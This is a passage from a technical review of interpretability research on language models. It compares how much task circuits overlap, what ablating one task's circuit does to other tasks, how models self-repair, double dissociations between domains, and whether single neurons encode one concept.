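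The steps are much the same. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before. Content-gatherer heads then carry information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, and mover heads copy its colour. The main difference is that the repetition marks what to look for, instead of what to avoid as it does in IOI.

The researchers kept the top 2% of heads at each step. The two circuits together contained 32 heads and shared 25 of them, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and one negative mover head belonged only to the IOI circuit, and three content-gatherer heads belonged only to the colour circuit.

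GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they gave no useful signal. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The researchers had told the model which colours were wrong, so the rise doesn't measure what the model could do unaided. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. This matters more than the rise, and it is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the count of 25 heads, because it shows that the inhibition heads affect the mover heads in the same way in both tasks.

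Merullo and colleagues found much less overlap with two other tasks. One was to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Of the 18 components in that circuit, four were also in the colour circuit and three in the IOI circuit. The other task was to name a country's capital. Four of the 16 components in that circuit were in both the colour and IOI circuits, and all four were mover heads, which copy an answer to the output. So mover heads seem to serve many tasks, while the processing before that step differs.

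The overlap between the IOI and colour tasks also shrank in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their top ten heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Four of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on the colour task, but they weren't among the most important ones there. A larger model has more heads that can copy, so two tasks can rely on different heads for the same step.

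### Counting and editing strings

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared three counting tasks, which were to continue a series of numerals, number words or months. To find each task's circuit, they removed parts of GPT-2 small for as long as performance on the task stayed above 80% of the original. Four heads were important in all three circuits, and removing any one of them lowered performance by 28% to 79%.

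The important heads appear to have the same function in each task. One head detects items that are in order. For example, it links months in sequence to earlier months but ignores jumbled numerals in the same prompt. A second head passes this information to the last word, where a third attends to the latest item. One of the later MLP blocks then seems to be mainly responsible for producing the next item, and removing it lowered performance by more than 90%.

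Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B, a model with about 60 times as many weights. Ablating the heads from any of its three counting circuits made the model fail on at least 92% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Ablating random heads made it fail on 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. Counting and arithmetic therefore seem to depend on some of the same heads. But the test prompts all involved sequences or arithmetic, so other abilities may depend on these heads too.

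In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer on ten ways of editing a string, such as copying it, reversing it or swapping its first and last items. For each operation, they looked for the smallest circuit that still reproduced the model's output. The circuits were made up of individual numbers in the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. Most pairs of circuits overlapped with a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting (moving the first item to the end) overlapped more, with an index between 0.36 and 0.42.

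However, these three circuits were worse at one another's tasks than some circuits that overlapped less. For example, the circuit for repeating a string twice copied strings with 90% accuracy, though the copying circuit couldn't repeat strings. The copying circuit was the smallest of the ten and lay mostly inside the others, as one would expect if copying is a step in more complex operations.

Some combinations of circuits could do things that neither circuit could do alone. The circuits for repeating and reversing both failed at "echo", which repeats only the last item of a string, but their union did it with 78% accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of some modularity. It is fairly weak evidence, because the full model contains every circuit and can do all ten operations, so adding enough parts must eventually restore echo. Combining circuits can also reduce accuracy. The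 reversing circuit reversed strings with 96% accuracy alone, but only 45% when combined with the swapping circuit.

### Less overlap across a wider range of tasks

These early studies covered a few tasks in a few models, most of them small. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Some neuroscientists argue that the brain handles the form of language in a network of regions separate from those that handle reasoning, and the paper tested whether language models have a similar division. Five of the tasks concerned form, such as making a verb agree with its subject or giving the plural of an invented word. The other five concerned content and included IOI, coloured objects and capitals.

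Each task's circuit was the smallest set of connections between components that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The median Jaccard index between two tasks' circuits was only 0.11. Among the tasks about form, the median was 0.15, much lower than we would expect if models had a single network for grammar. IOI, coloured objects and a task about tracking which object is in which box overlapped more, with an average of 0.27. The highest index was 0.43, between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, so even these two nearly identical tasks shared less than half of their combined connections.

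Some of the overlap had little to do with any particular task. Every circuit included every MLP block, and most of the connections common to all the circuits ran between MLP blocks. Excluding the connections common to all the circuits shrank each circuit by at least half but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the full model's performance it recovered. This measure did show the expected division between form and content. Median recovery was 0.11 between two form tasks and 0.14 between two content tasks, but across the two groups it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When they grouped tasks by which circuits solved them best, all five form tasks ended up together. These circuits apparently have something in common that counting connections doesn't capture. But the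 medians were low even between tasks of the same kind, so a typical circuit was still a poor substitute for another.

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, found that the overlap between tasks depended on the importance of the attention heads they counted. They studied grammar, arithmetic and arithmetic word problems in Google's Gemma-9B. In each of 20 trials per task, they searched for a small set of heads that the model needed to distinguish correct examples from incorrect ones. They ranked heads by how often the search selected them.

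With a loose cutoff that included many weaker heads, arithmetic overlapped more with grammar (about 20%) than with word problems. With a stricter cutoff, it overlapped slightly more with word problems (about 10%) than with grammar (about 9%). The most frequently selected heads barely overlapped, even between the two tasks that involve arithmetic. This suggests the most important heads are mostly specific to one task. But the selected heads also varied between trials of the same task, so some of the difference between tasks may come from the search itself.

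Similar tasks may use different parts of a network because training never led it to reuse the same ones. Csordás and colleagues also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled differently for each task. Only the first layer had to change, to undo the shuffle, yet the network reused few of the weights in its later layers until it had almost no free ones left. Another network learned to add and multiply numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depended mostly on whether tasks had the same inputs and outputs, and much less on how similar the tasks were.

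They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a module can serve two tasks only if its inputs have the same form in both. Reuse may be easier to learn in transformers than in the simple networks in these experiments, since a transformer's parts all read from the same residual stream and its attention heads can move information between positions. That could help explain why GPT-2 Medium used so many of the same heads for names and colours.

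### Features that work across languages and contexts

Lindsey and colleagues looked at features instead of components and found extensive reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to the answer, with the less influential ones removed. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three graphs. The degree of sharing is therefore 74% by activity or 37% by influence.

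Interventions showed that the shared features affect the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for "opposite" and activated features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using, though the synonym features had to be several times stronger than normal. The researchers could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the language of the answer, without disturbing the rest of the computation.

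The circuit for finding a word's opposite is both shared and modular. The model uses the same "opposite" features in several languages, but a researcher can replace them without changing the input word or the output language. A developer probably could not use these features to remove the model's knowledge of opposites in French alone, but might be able to remove it in every language at once.

The researchers also compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at the start and end of the model, where it processes the words of a particular language. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. In the GPT-2 family, however, larger models had less overlap between their most important heads. These results are compatible, because a larger model can represent meaning more generally and still have more interchangeable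 heads for the same step.

The arithmetic features show how different circuits can use the same step. When the model dates a journal citation, five features in the graph also appear in plain sums, including the one for adding 6 and 9. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9". But other features indicate that the expression isn't finished, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate result to reach 27.

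Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because their method worked on them, so the examples don't show how common such reuse is. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. In the "opposite" example, the graph misses an important link that seems to run through attention.

### Why the counts cannot settle the question

Some overlap will occur by chance, and larger circuits will have more of it. Suppose two random circuits each contain a fraction p of a model's units. They share about p² of the units and together cover 2p − p², so their expected Jaccard index is

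J = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The following table applies this formula to three of the studies.

| Comparison | Share of units in each circuit | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for IOI and coloured objects (Merullo and colleagues) | about 7% | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Output values for most pairs of string edits (Mondorf and colleagues) | up to 39% | up to 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
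| Connections for the median pair of tasks (Hanna and colleagues) | about 1% to 3% | about 0.01 | 0.11 |

The median overlap of 0.11 is about ten times what chance would produce, though it is lower than the 0.20 to 0.30 for string edits. For the largest string-edit circuits, most of the overlap could be due to chance. Random circuits are also a lenient comparison, because important parts tend to be of certain types and in certain layers. A stricter test would compare each circuit with random parts of the same type from the same layers.

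Differences in circuit size also lower some of these figures. In the study by Hanna and colleagues, the verb agreement circuit contained on average 0.71% of a model's connections and the coloured objects circuit contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the index would be only about 0.24.

Measured overlap also depends on whether a study counts components or the connections between them. Two circuits can include the same head but connect it differently, which Merullo and colleagues would count as sharing but Hanna and colleagues would not. This may be one reason why IOI and coloured objects overlap so much more in the earlier study. It is probably not the only one, since Hanna and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they counted whole components. The two studies also used different models, cutoffs and methods of finding circuits.

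Even a better count of shared parts would not show whether two tasks use the same algorithm. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting strings share many parts but perform poorly on one another's tasks, while the top heads in GPT-2 XL differ between tasks even though many have the same function. Running one task's circuit on another task is more informative, but it tests only whether the circuit is sufficient for that task. A developer who wants to remove a model's ability to do one of the tasks needs to know how much the other relies on the parts they share, and measuring that requires ablating those parts.

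## What else breaks when one task's circuit is switched off?

When researchers ablate one task's circuit, the damage to other tasks depends on the size of the parts they ablate. Li and Subramani tested circuits made of components and circuits made of single neurons in the same five models. With component circuits, accuracy on a task fell about as much when they ablated another task's circuit as when they ablated its own. With neuron circuits, accuracy fell far more when they ablated the task's own circuit.

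### How the experiment worked

Two of the six tasks were adding two-digit numbers and evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)". Two others, IOI and a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage, have the answer in the prompt. The last two were ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, both sets of multiple-choice science exam questions. The models were two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and one of Qwen3.

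For each task, the researchers paired 1,000 prompts with altered versions that have different answers. They scored every part of the model on each prompt with EAP-IG and, separately, with RelP. A task's circuit consists of the parts that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. The researchers set the output of those parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts per task. As a control, they did the same with random sets of parts from outside the circuit, matched for size and for the mix of heads and MLP blocks.

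The choice of altered prompts limits what a circuit can contain. In the multiple-choice tasks, the altered version only reorders the answer options, so the right letter changes but the question doesn't. Parts of the model that store the relevant science may behave much the same in both versions and so get low scores. The ARC circuits may therefore have more to do with picking the right letter than with storing scientific knowledge.

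### Components and neurons give opposite results

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean, percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits barely changed between prompts, but under EAP-IG they also changed little between tasks. RelP's larger gap of 5.4 points comes from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1 and 1.

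Neuron circuits had almost no overlap between tasks, except for the two sets of ARC questions. But this doesn't show that different tasks use different neurons, because the circuits also varied greatly between prompts within a task. A task's circuit includes only the neurons that recur across its prompts, which leaves out most of the neurons used on any one prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, each prompt's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, while a task's circuit has about 2,200 on average.

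The component result is partly a consequence of the 10% cutoff. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and EAP-IG gives nearly all the top 24 places to MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, whatever the tasks. A model with nearly all its MLP blocks set to zero is also unlikely to do any task well, and if every task fails, the gap must be near zero. The Llama and Qwen circuits contain more heads, but many still include more than half of the MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit became specific in most models. The near-zero gap is therefore good evidence that a large set of whole blocks is too coarse a target, but weaker evidence that the tasks need the same computations.

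Ablating a neuron circuit also harms other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the neuron circuit for addition removed all of the model's accuracy at addition, and ablating the circuits for the colour question and the two ARC sets removed 55% to 72% of accuracy on their own tasks. But these four tasks lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy, on average, when the researchers ablated another task's circuit. A developer who removed one of these abilities this way could expect serious damage to the others. Larger circuits were less specific. When the researchers kept the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10%, the average gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG.

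Li and Subramani found that SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons in both consistency and specificity, even though each feature is supposed to stand for one concept. The average gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. A task's circuit covered 17.3% of each prompt's features on average, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where coverage rose from 4% to 41%. Feature circuits were much smaller, and switching off an average of 226 features did about as much damage as switching off 2,242 neurons. A larger autoencoder didn't improve consistency. The test covered only one model, and its autoencoders failed to reconstruct up to about half of the variation in some layers.

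### The parts that every task uses

In Llama-3.2-3B, the component circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of all the MLP blocks in the model. Given how many blocks each circuit contains, only about three would be common to all six by chance.

The other three parts were attention heads, and none of them seems specific to one task. One directs 76% of its attention to the start-of-text marker, which carries no information about the question. Another attends mostly to the body of the prompt, often to the words that matter for the task, such as the digits in a sum or the names in an IOI sentence. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt.

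Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks do general work that all later processing depends on, such as turning tokens into a usable representation, but they didn't examine what the blocks compute. In a lesion study, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), damage to MLP weights made models produce vague, short or formulaic text that drifted away from the prompt, and in some cases only punctuation or repeated function words. A model in that state will fail a science exam, but we can't infer from the failure where it stores scientific knowledge.

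If the shared parts of circuits serve many tasks, the parts exclusive to one circuit might be the task's own mechanism. To test this, the researchers took only the components that appeared in every prompt's circuit, split each pair of component circuits into the parts they share and the parts exclusive to each, and ablated these sets separately. Ablating the shared parts did the most damage to every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive parts usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the task they came from, and for three of the six tasks it did little more damage than ablating random parts. So subtracting the shared parts from a component circuit doesn't usually leave a module specific to its task.

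Addition was the exception, as ablating the parts exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This fits with addition's circuit already being specific when the circuits were very small. Addition may depend much more heavily on a few components than the other tasks do, though even those components have other uses.

IOI was a different kind of exception. Ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, and so did ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts in Gemma 2 2B. But when the researchers ablated the top-scoring features for each prompt separately, the correct name became more than 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

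### Two methods, two circuits

The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than those EAP-IG found for different tasks (0.56). A circuit's contents were therefore easier to predict from the method than from the task. The two methods' scores for the same components were only weakly correlated, and EAP-IG favoured earlier layers and, especially in the Gemma models, MLP blocks.

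This makes it hard to identify a single circuit as "the" circuit for a task. The two methods agreed even less on neurons, with an index of 0.16, yet the circuits they found were equally necessary. Switching off either of two largely different sets of neurons can break a task, presumably because the task depends on many more neurons than either set contains. Such a set may be a useful target for removal, but it doesn't fully describe how the model does the task. The main contrast between components and neurons appears with both methods.

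### Does it matter how researchers switch a part off?

Setting a part's output to zero may cause damage unrelated to the part's function. If a neuron's output is normally close to 5 and varies only slightly, zero is a value that later layers never received in training. Replacing the output with its average instead removes the information about the particular prompt but keeps the typical level.

Li and Subramani repeated their experiments this way and got similar results. For components, the specificity gap rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points under EAP-IG and from 5.4 to 6.9 under RelP. For neurons, it rose from 29.4 to 36.1 under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 30.7 under RelP. The small increases suggest that the abnormal values caused some of the damage to other tasks, but not much.

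It is harder to rule out that accuracy falls simply because the model has lost capacity. In OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model with 272 components, the circuit for the colour question was built from the top 30% of components. At the end of training, ablating this circuit reduced accuracy from at least 93% to about 29%, while ablating random sets of the same number and type of components reduced it to between 38% and 63%. When the circuit was built from only the top 10%, ablating matched random sets reduced accuracy as much as ablating the circuit, so the drop alone did not show that the circuit was important.

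In Llama-3.2-3B, the component circuit for addition includes all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for the random control set drawn from outside the circuit. The control therefore can't match the circuit's mix of component types, and the necessity of 0.56 for EAP-IG's component circuits may be too high. Neuron circuits don't have this problem because they take up only a small share of the available neurons.

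### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is, because other parts may make up for its loss, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit. Researchers detect this self-repair by comparing a part's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the part's own output raises the score of the right answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when they ablate the part and let the rest of the network respond. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but its total effect is only 0.2, changes elsewhere have made up the other 0.3.

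McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the leading answer's lost score. Some of this came from another attention layer contributing more than before. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score but lowered it less after the ablation. The model compensated in this way despite being trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn to compensate.

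In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that self-repair also happens when a single head is ablated on ordinary text, across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attribute the repair of around 30% of a typical head's direct effect to rescaling, which involves no backup. Before producing its output, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, including other evidence for the right answer.

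Another mechanism is erasure, in which later neurons cancel part of what an earlier head wrote. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of the right answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, and the score falls by only 0.3. No other part has taken over the head's function, though the 0.7 difference between the head's direct contribution and the drop in score can look like repair.

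Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion weights that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They then measured how much each later part contributed to the right verdict:

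E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of the 81 parts tested, 68 fitted a straight line with a clear slope. An emergency backup's contribution should instead stay level until the signal has fallen far enough, and then rise. In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so the part already opposes the signal in normal operation, and its opposition fades as the signal does.

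On this view, setting a neuron's value to zero, to its average or to its value from another prompt is the same intervention at different strengths, and researchers usually don't know which strength they have applied. The study doesn't show that all self-repair works this way, because it covers a single task and the researchers selected parts whose outputs clearly related to words for truth and falsity.

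The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a harder case. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the three main name-mover heads lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating the eight backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in this circuit and found that seven fitted their straight line, all with negative slopes, so even here some of the apparent backup may be fading opposition. Whichever explanation is right, ablating heads one at a time greatly underestimates how much the task depends on them together.

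This is a problem for methods such as EAP-IG and RelP, which score the parts of an intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that such scores can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They instead ablate the known circuit first, then look for parts whose ablation has become more damaging. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

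A model's ability to compensate for ablations can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten retrieval heads one after another in Pythia-410M, a small open model. With each ablation, the net contribution of the backup heads grew, and the heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less. By the tenth ablation, there was almost no suppression left to remove. An ablation that seems harmless can therefore leave the model less able to compensate for a later one.

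Self-repair can bias the specificity gap in either direction. The gap will be too small if the model compensates for the loss of a task's own circuit, and too large if it compensates for the loss of another task's circuit, since that can hide the fact that the task may have been using parts of it. The second error matters less to a developer who is trying to remove one ability and mainly wants the other task to keep working. But if the target ability survives in backup parts, the developer hasn't removed it.

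### Double dissociation

Suppose an ablation ruins a model's arithmetic and leaves its grammar intact. The two abilities may depend on separate parts, or arithmetic may just be more fragile, so that damage almost anywhere would affect it first. Neuropsychologists face the same difficulty with brain injuries. If one patient has lost arithmetic but kept grammar, they look for another with the reverse pattern. Fragility alone can't explain this pair of results, called a double dissociation, because arithmetic would have to be more fragile than grammar in one patient and less fragile in the other.

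Hanna and colleagues point out that researchers studying people have to rely on accidental injuries or coarse brain stimulation. In a network, researchers can choose which parts to ablate, so they can test every pair of tasks in both directions. Li and Subramani's component circuits mostly fail this test. Ablating the parts exclusive to addition largely spares the other tasks, but ablating the parts exclusive to those tasks doesn't break them while sparing addition. This is a single dissociation, which could occur because addition is more easily disrupted than the other tasks.

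Two tasks can share part of a circuit and still show a double dissociation. They might begin with the same step and then use different ones. Ablating a later step would break only the task that uses it, while ablating the first step would break both. A double dissociation may still be enough for a developer who wants to remove one ability, since that requires only a part that the unwanted ability depends on and the others can do without.

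*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind. It compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks belong to four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers found the top 0.1% of neurons (about 1,300 to 2,500, depending on the model) and disabled them while the model did each of the other tasks.

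| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Switching off one task's circuit reduced performance by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The pattern holds in both directions, so it is a double dissociation between domains. When the researchers disabled language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly. Disabling neurons for physical reasoning left the models' sentences grammatical but made their conclusions wrong.

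Han and colleagues disabled neurons in a gentler way than setting them to zero. To test whether the addition neurons matter for verb agreement, for example, they would give the model "The actresses" but set those neurons to the values they would have had for "The actress". This disturbs only information that differs between the two versions, so neurons that do the same general work in both would keep doing it. The method could therefore have hidden the tasks' reliance on shared neurons, but Han and colleagues report similar results when they replaced the values with zeros or averages.

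When Han and colleagues switched off one domain's circuit, the other domains suffered much less damage than tasks did in Gemma 2 2B, where switching off another task's neuron circuit reduced performance by 26% to 31%. One likely reason is that Han and colleagues ablated a much smaller share of the neurons, about 0.1% compared with nearly 1%. Their models were also at least six times as large as any in Li and Subramani's main experiments, and Li and Subramani suggest that larger models may have room for more distinct circuits. In GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, Han and colleagues found a division between language and the other domains, but none among the three kinds of reasoning.

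Some of the similarity within a domain may come from wording. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. The effect remained after controlling for similarity of meaning, so wording probably isn't the whole explanation.

These results support modularity between broad domains but also show extensive sharing within them. Disabling the neurons for one kind of formal reasoning would barely affect the model's grammar, but it would cut accuracy on other kinds of formal reasoning by about a third. Dangerous knowledge usually shares a domain with harmless abilities, and this type of ablation damages those abilities more than it damages abilities in other domains.

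Removing language-specific information may even improve a model's reasoning. *When Less Language is More* (2025) describes an intervention that removes the components of a model's activations that are specific to a language, such as German, from the middle layers and restores them in later ones. This improved reasoning across languages in several families of models. The models can apparently reason without this information in their middle layers, and it may interfere.

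Lesions of attention heads look much less modular. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with a particular type of aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows brain damage. It searched separately on two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich, and examined nine pairs of lesions in which each lesion produced the intended impairment on its own task. Only one of the 18 lesions also produced it on the other task. Seven of the pairs had heads in common, but removing only those heads didn't produce the impairment on either task. If there is a set of heads for a general language ability, searching on a single task didn't find it.

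## Do single neurons in large models mix unrelated concepts?

In Li and Subramani's experiments, circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits made of components. A developer who wants to remove one ability might therefore do best to target neurons, especially if each neuron deals with a single concept. From about 2020, most interpretability researchers thought that few neurons deal with only one. Several groups have since challenged this view with evidence suggesting that most neurons in large models have a role that a person can describe in a few words. But a neuron with such a role can still serve many unrelated facts and tasks.

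### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recounts how findings like this discouraged him and other researchers. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" as a pattern across unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This was the original example of superposition. They found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the network's last layer.

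In 2022, Anthropic researchers wrote in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that polysemanticity seemed especially severe in transformer language models, and that they couldn't make progress on large models without understanding the MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues then used a toy model to show why a network might benefit from mixing concepts.

Two attempts in 2023 to score how interpretable neurons are gave poor results. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) rated neurons in a small one-layer transformer from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. At OpenAI, a project started by Cammarata used a language model to explain neurons automatically. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable. Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field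 moved to sparse autoencoders.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features were unfair to neurons. Earlier studies used the entries of an MLP block's output vector, which is the sum of all its neurons' outputs, as their baseline. Every neuron in the block contributes to every entry, so the effect of a few neurons is spread across many entries. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. Scoring the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

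The researchers tested verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to prefer "have" to "has". The model has about 459,000 neurons. The researchers left the highest-scoring ones unchanged and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each word, were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating those same neurons removed nearly all of that preference.

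They also repeated Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, which asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B, small sets of neurons represented the step from the city to the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

This shows that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but not that each is used for only one concept. A neuron that is crucial for verb agreement might also help the model name rivers.

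### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that he and others misread the early evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article "We were looking at it wrong". The car feature spread into dog neurons, but Cammarata found that no later neuron takes that combination as input, so the network wasn't using it to store "car". He knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

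His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with design changes, developed since its release, that were meant to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, it should have persisted.

He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions used one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds. The superposition account predicts that networks combine unrelated things to save room, but he did not find this at any size. However, this is an image-recognition network, and he judged for himself what counted as easy to interpret.

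Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from one pattern to a neighbouring one, and then from that one to another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would think it combined two unrelated patterns.

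If a neuron mixes concepts because of superposition, we can't tell from one concept's meaning what else an ablation will damage. If the neuron's meaning instead broadened step by step through recursive generalization, the damage should fall on things connected to the concept, although the connection may be visible only in the training history.

One weakness of this explanation is that a person can link almost any two things through enough intermediate steps. A claim that a neuron's jobs are related is more convincing if the researcher watched the neuron develop, as Cammarata did in some cases. Related jobs also don't rule out compression, because when Prieto and colleagues compressed words from real text into too few dimensions, words with related meanings ended up close together.

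### How many jobs does a neuron have?

In most recent language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream, and the result can be positive or negative. The neuron can therefore either add its fixed vector to the stream or subtract it. Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that

- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots,
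- about 7% have two related jobs,
- and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

Counting poles separately overstates how selective it would be to ablate a whole neuron. A neuron that detects legal language when positive and football when negative has one concept at each pole, but ablating it affects both subjects. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main function at each pole, and those two functions might be unrelated. A developer could avoid this problem by blocking only the positive or only the negative activations.

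The figure also depends on which activations the researcher counts and what the researcher treats as one thing. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly in stories about other voyages and in passages about steam engines. Whether it has one job or several depends on whether those weak activations count. The researcher must also decide, for example, whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing. Cammarata cautions against taking any single score too seriously. When he looked closely at strong activations in small samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

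*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. On every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

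This suggests that researchers can learn most of what a neuron does from its strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. It doesn't mean that the model can do without 92.2% of its neurons, because the strongest neurons differ from token to token. A small average rise in loss can also hide large errors on rare tokens.

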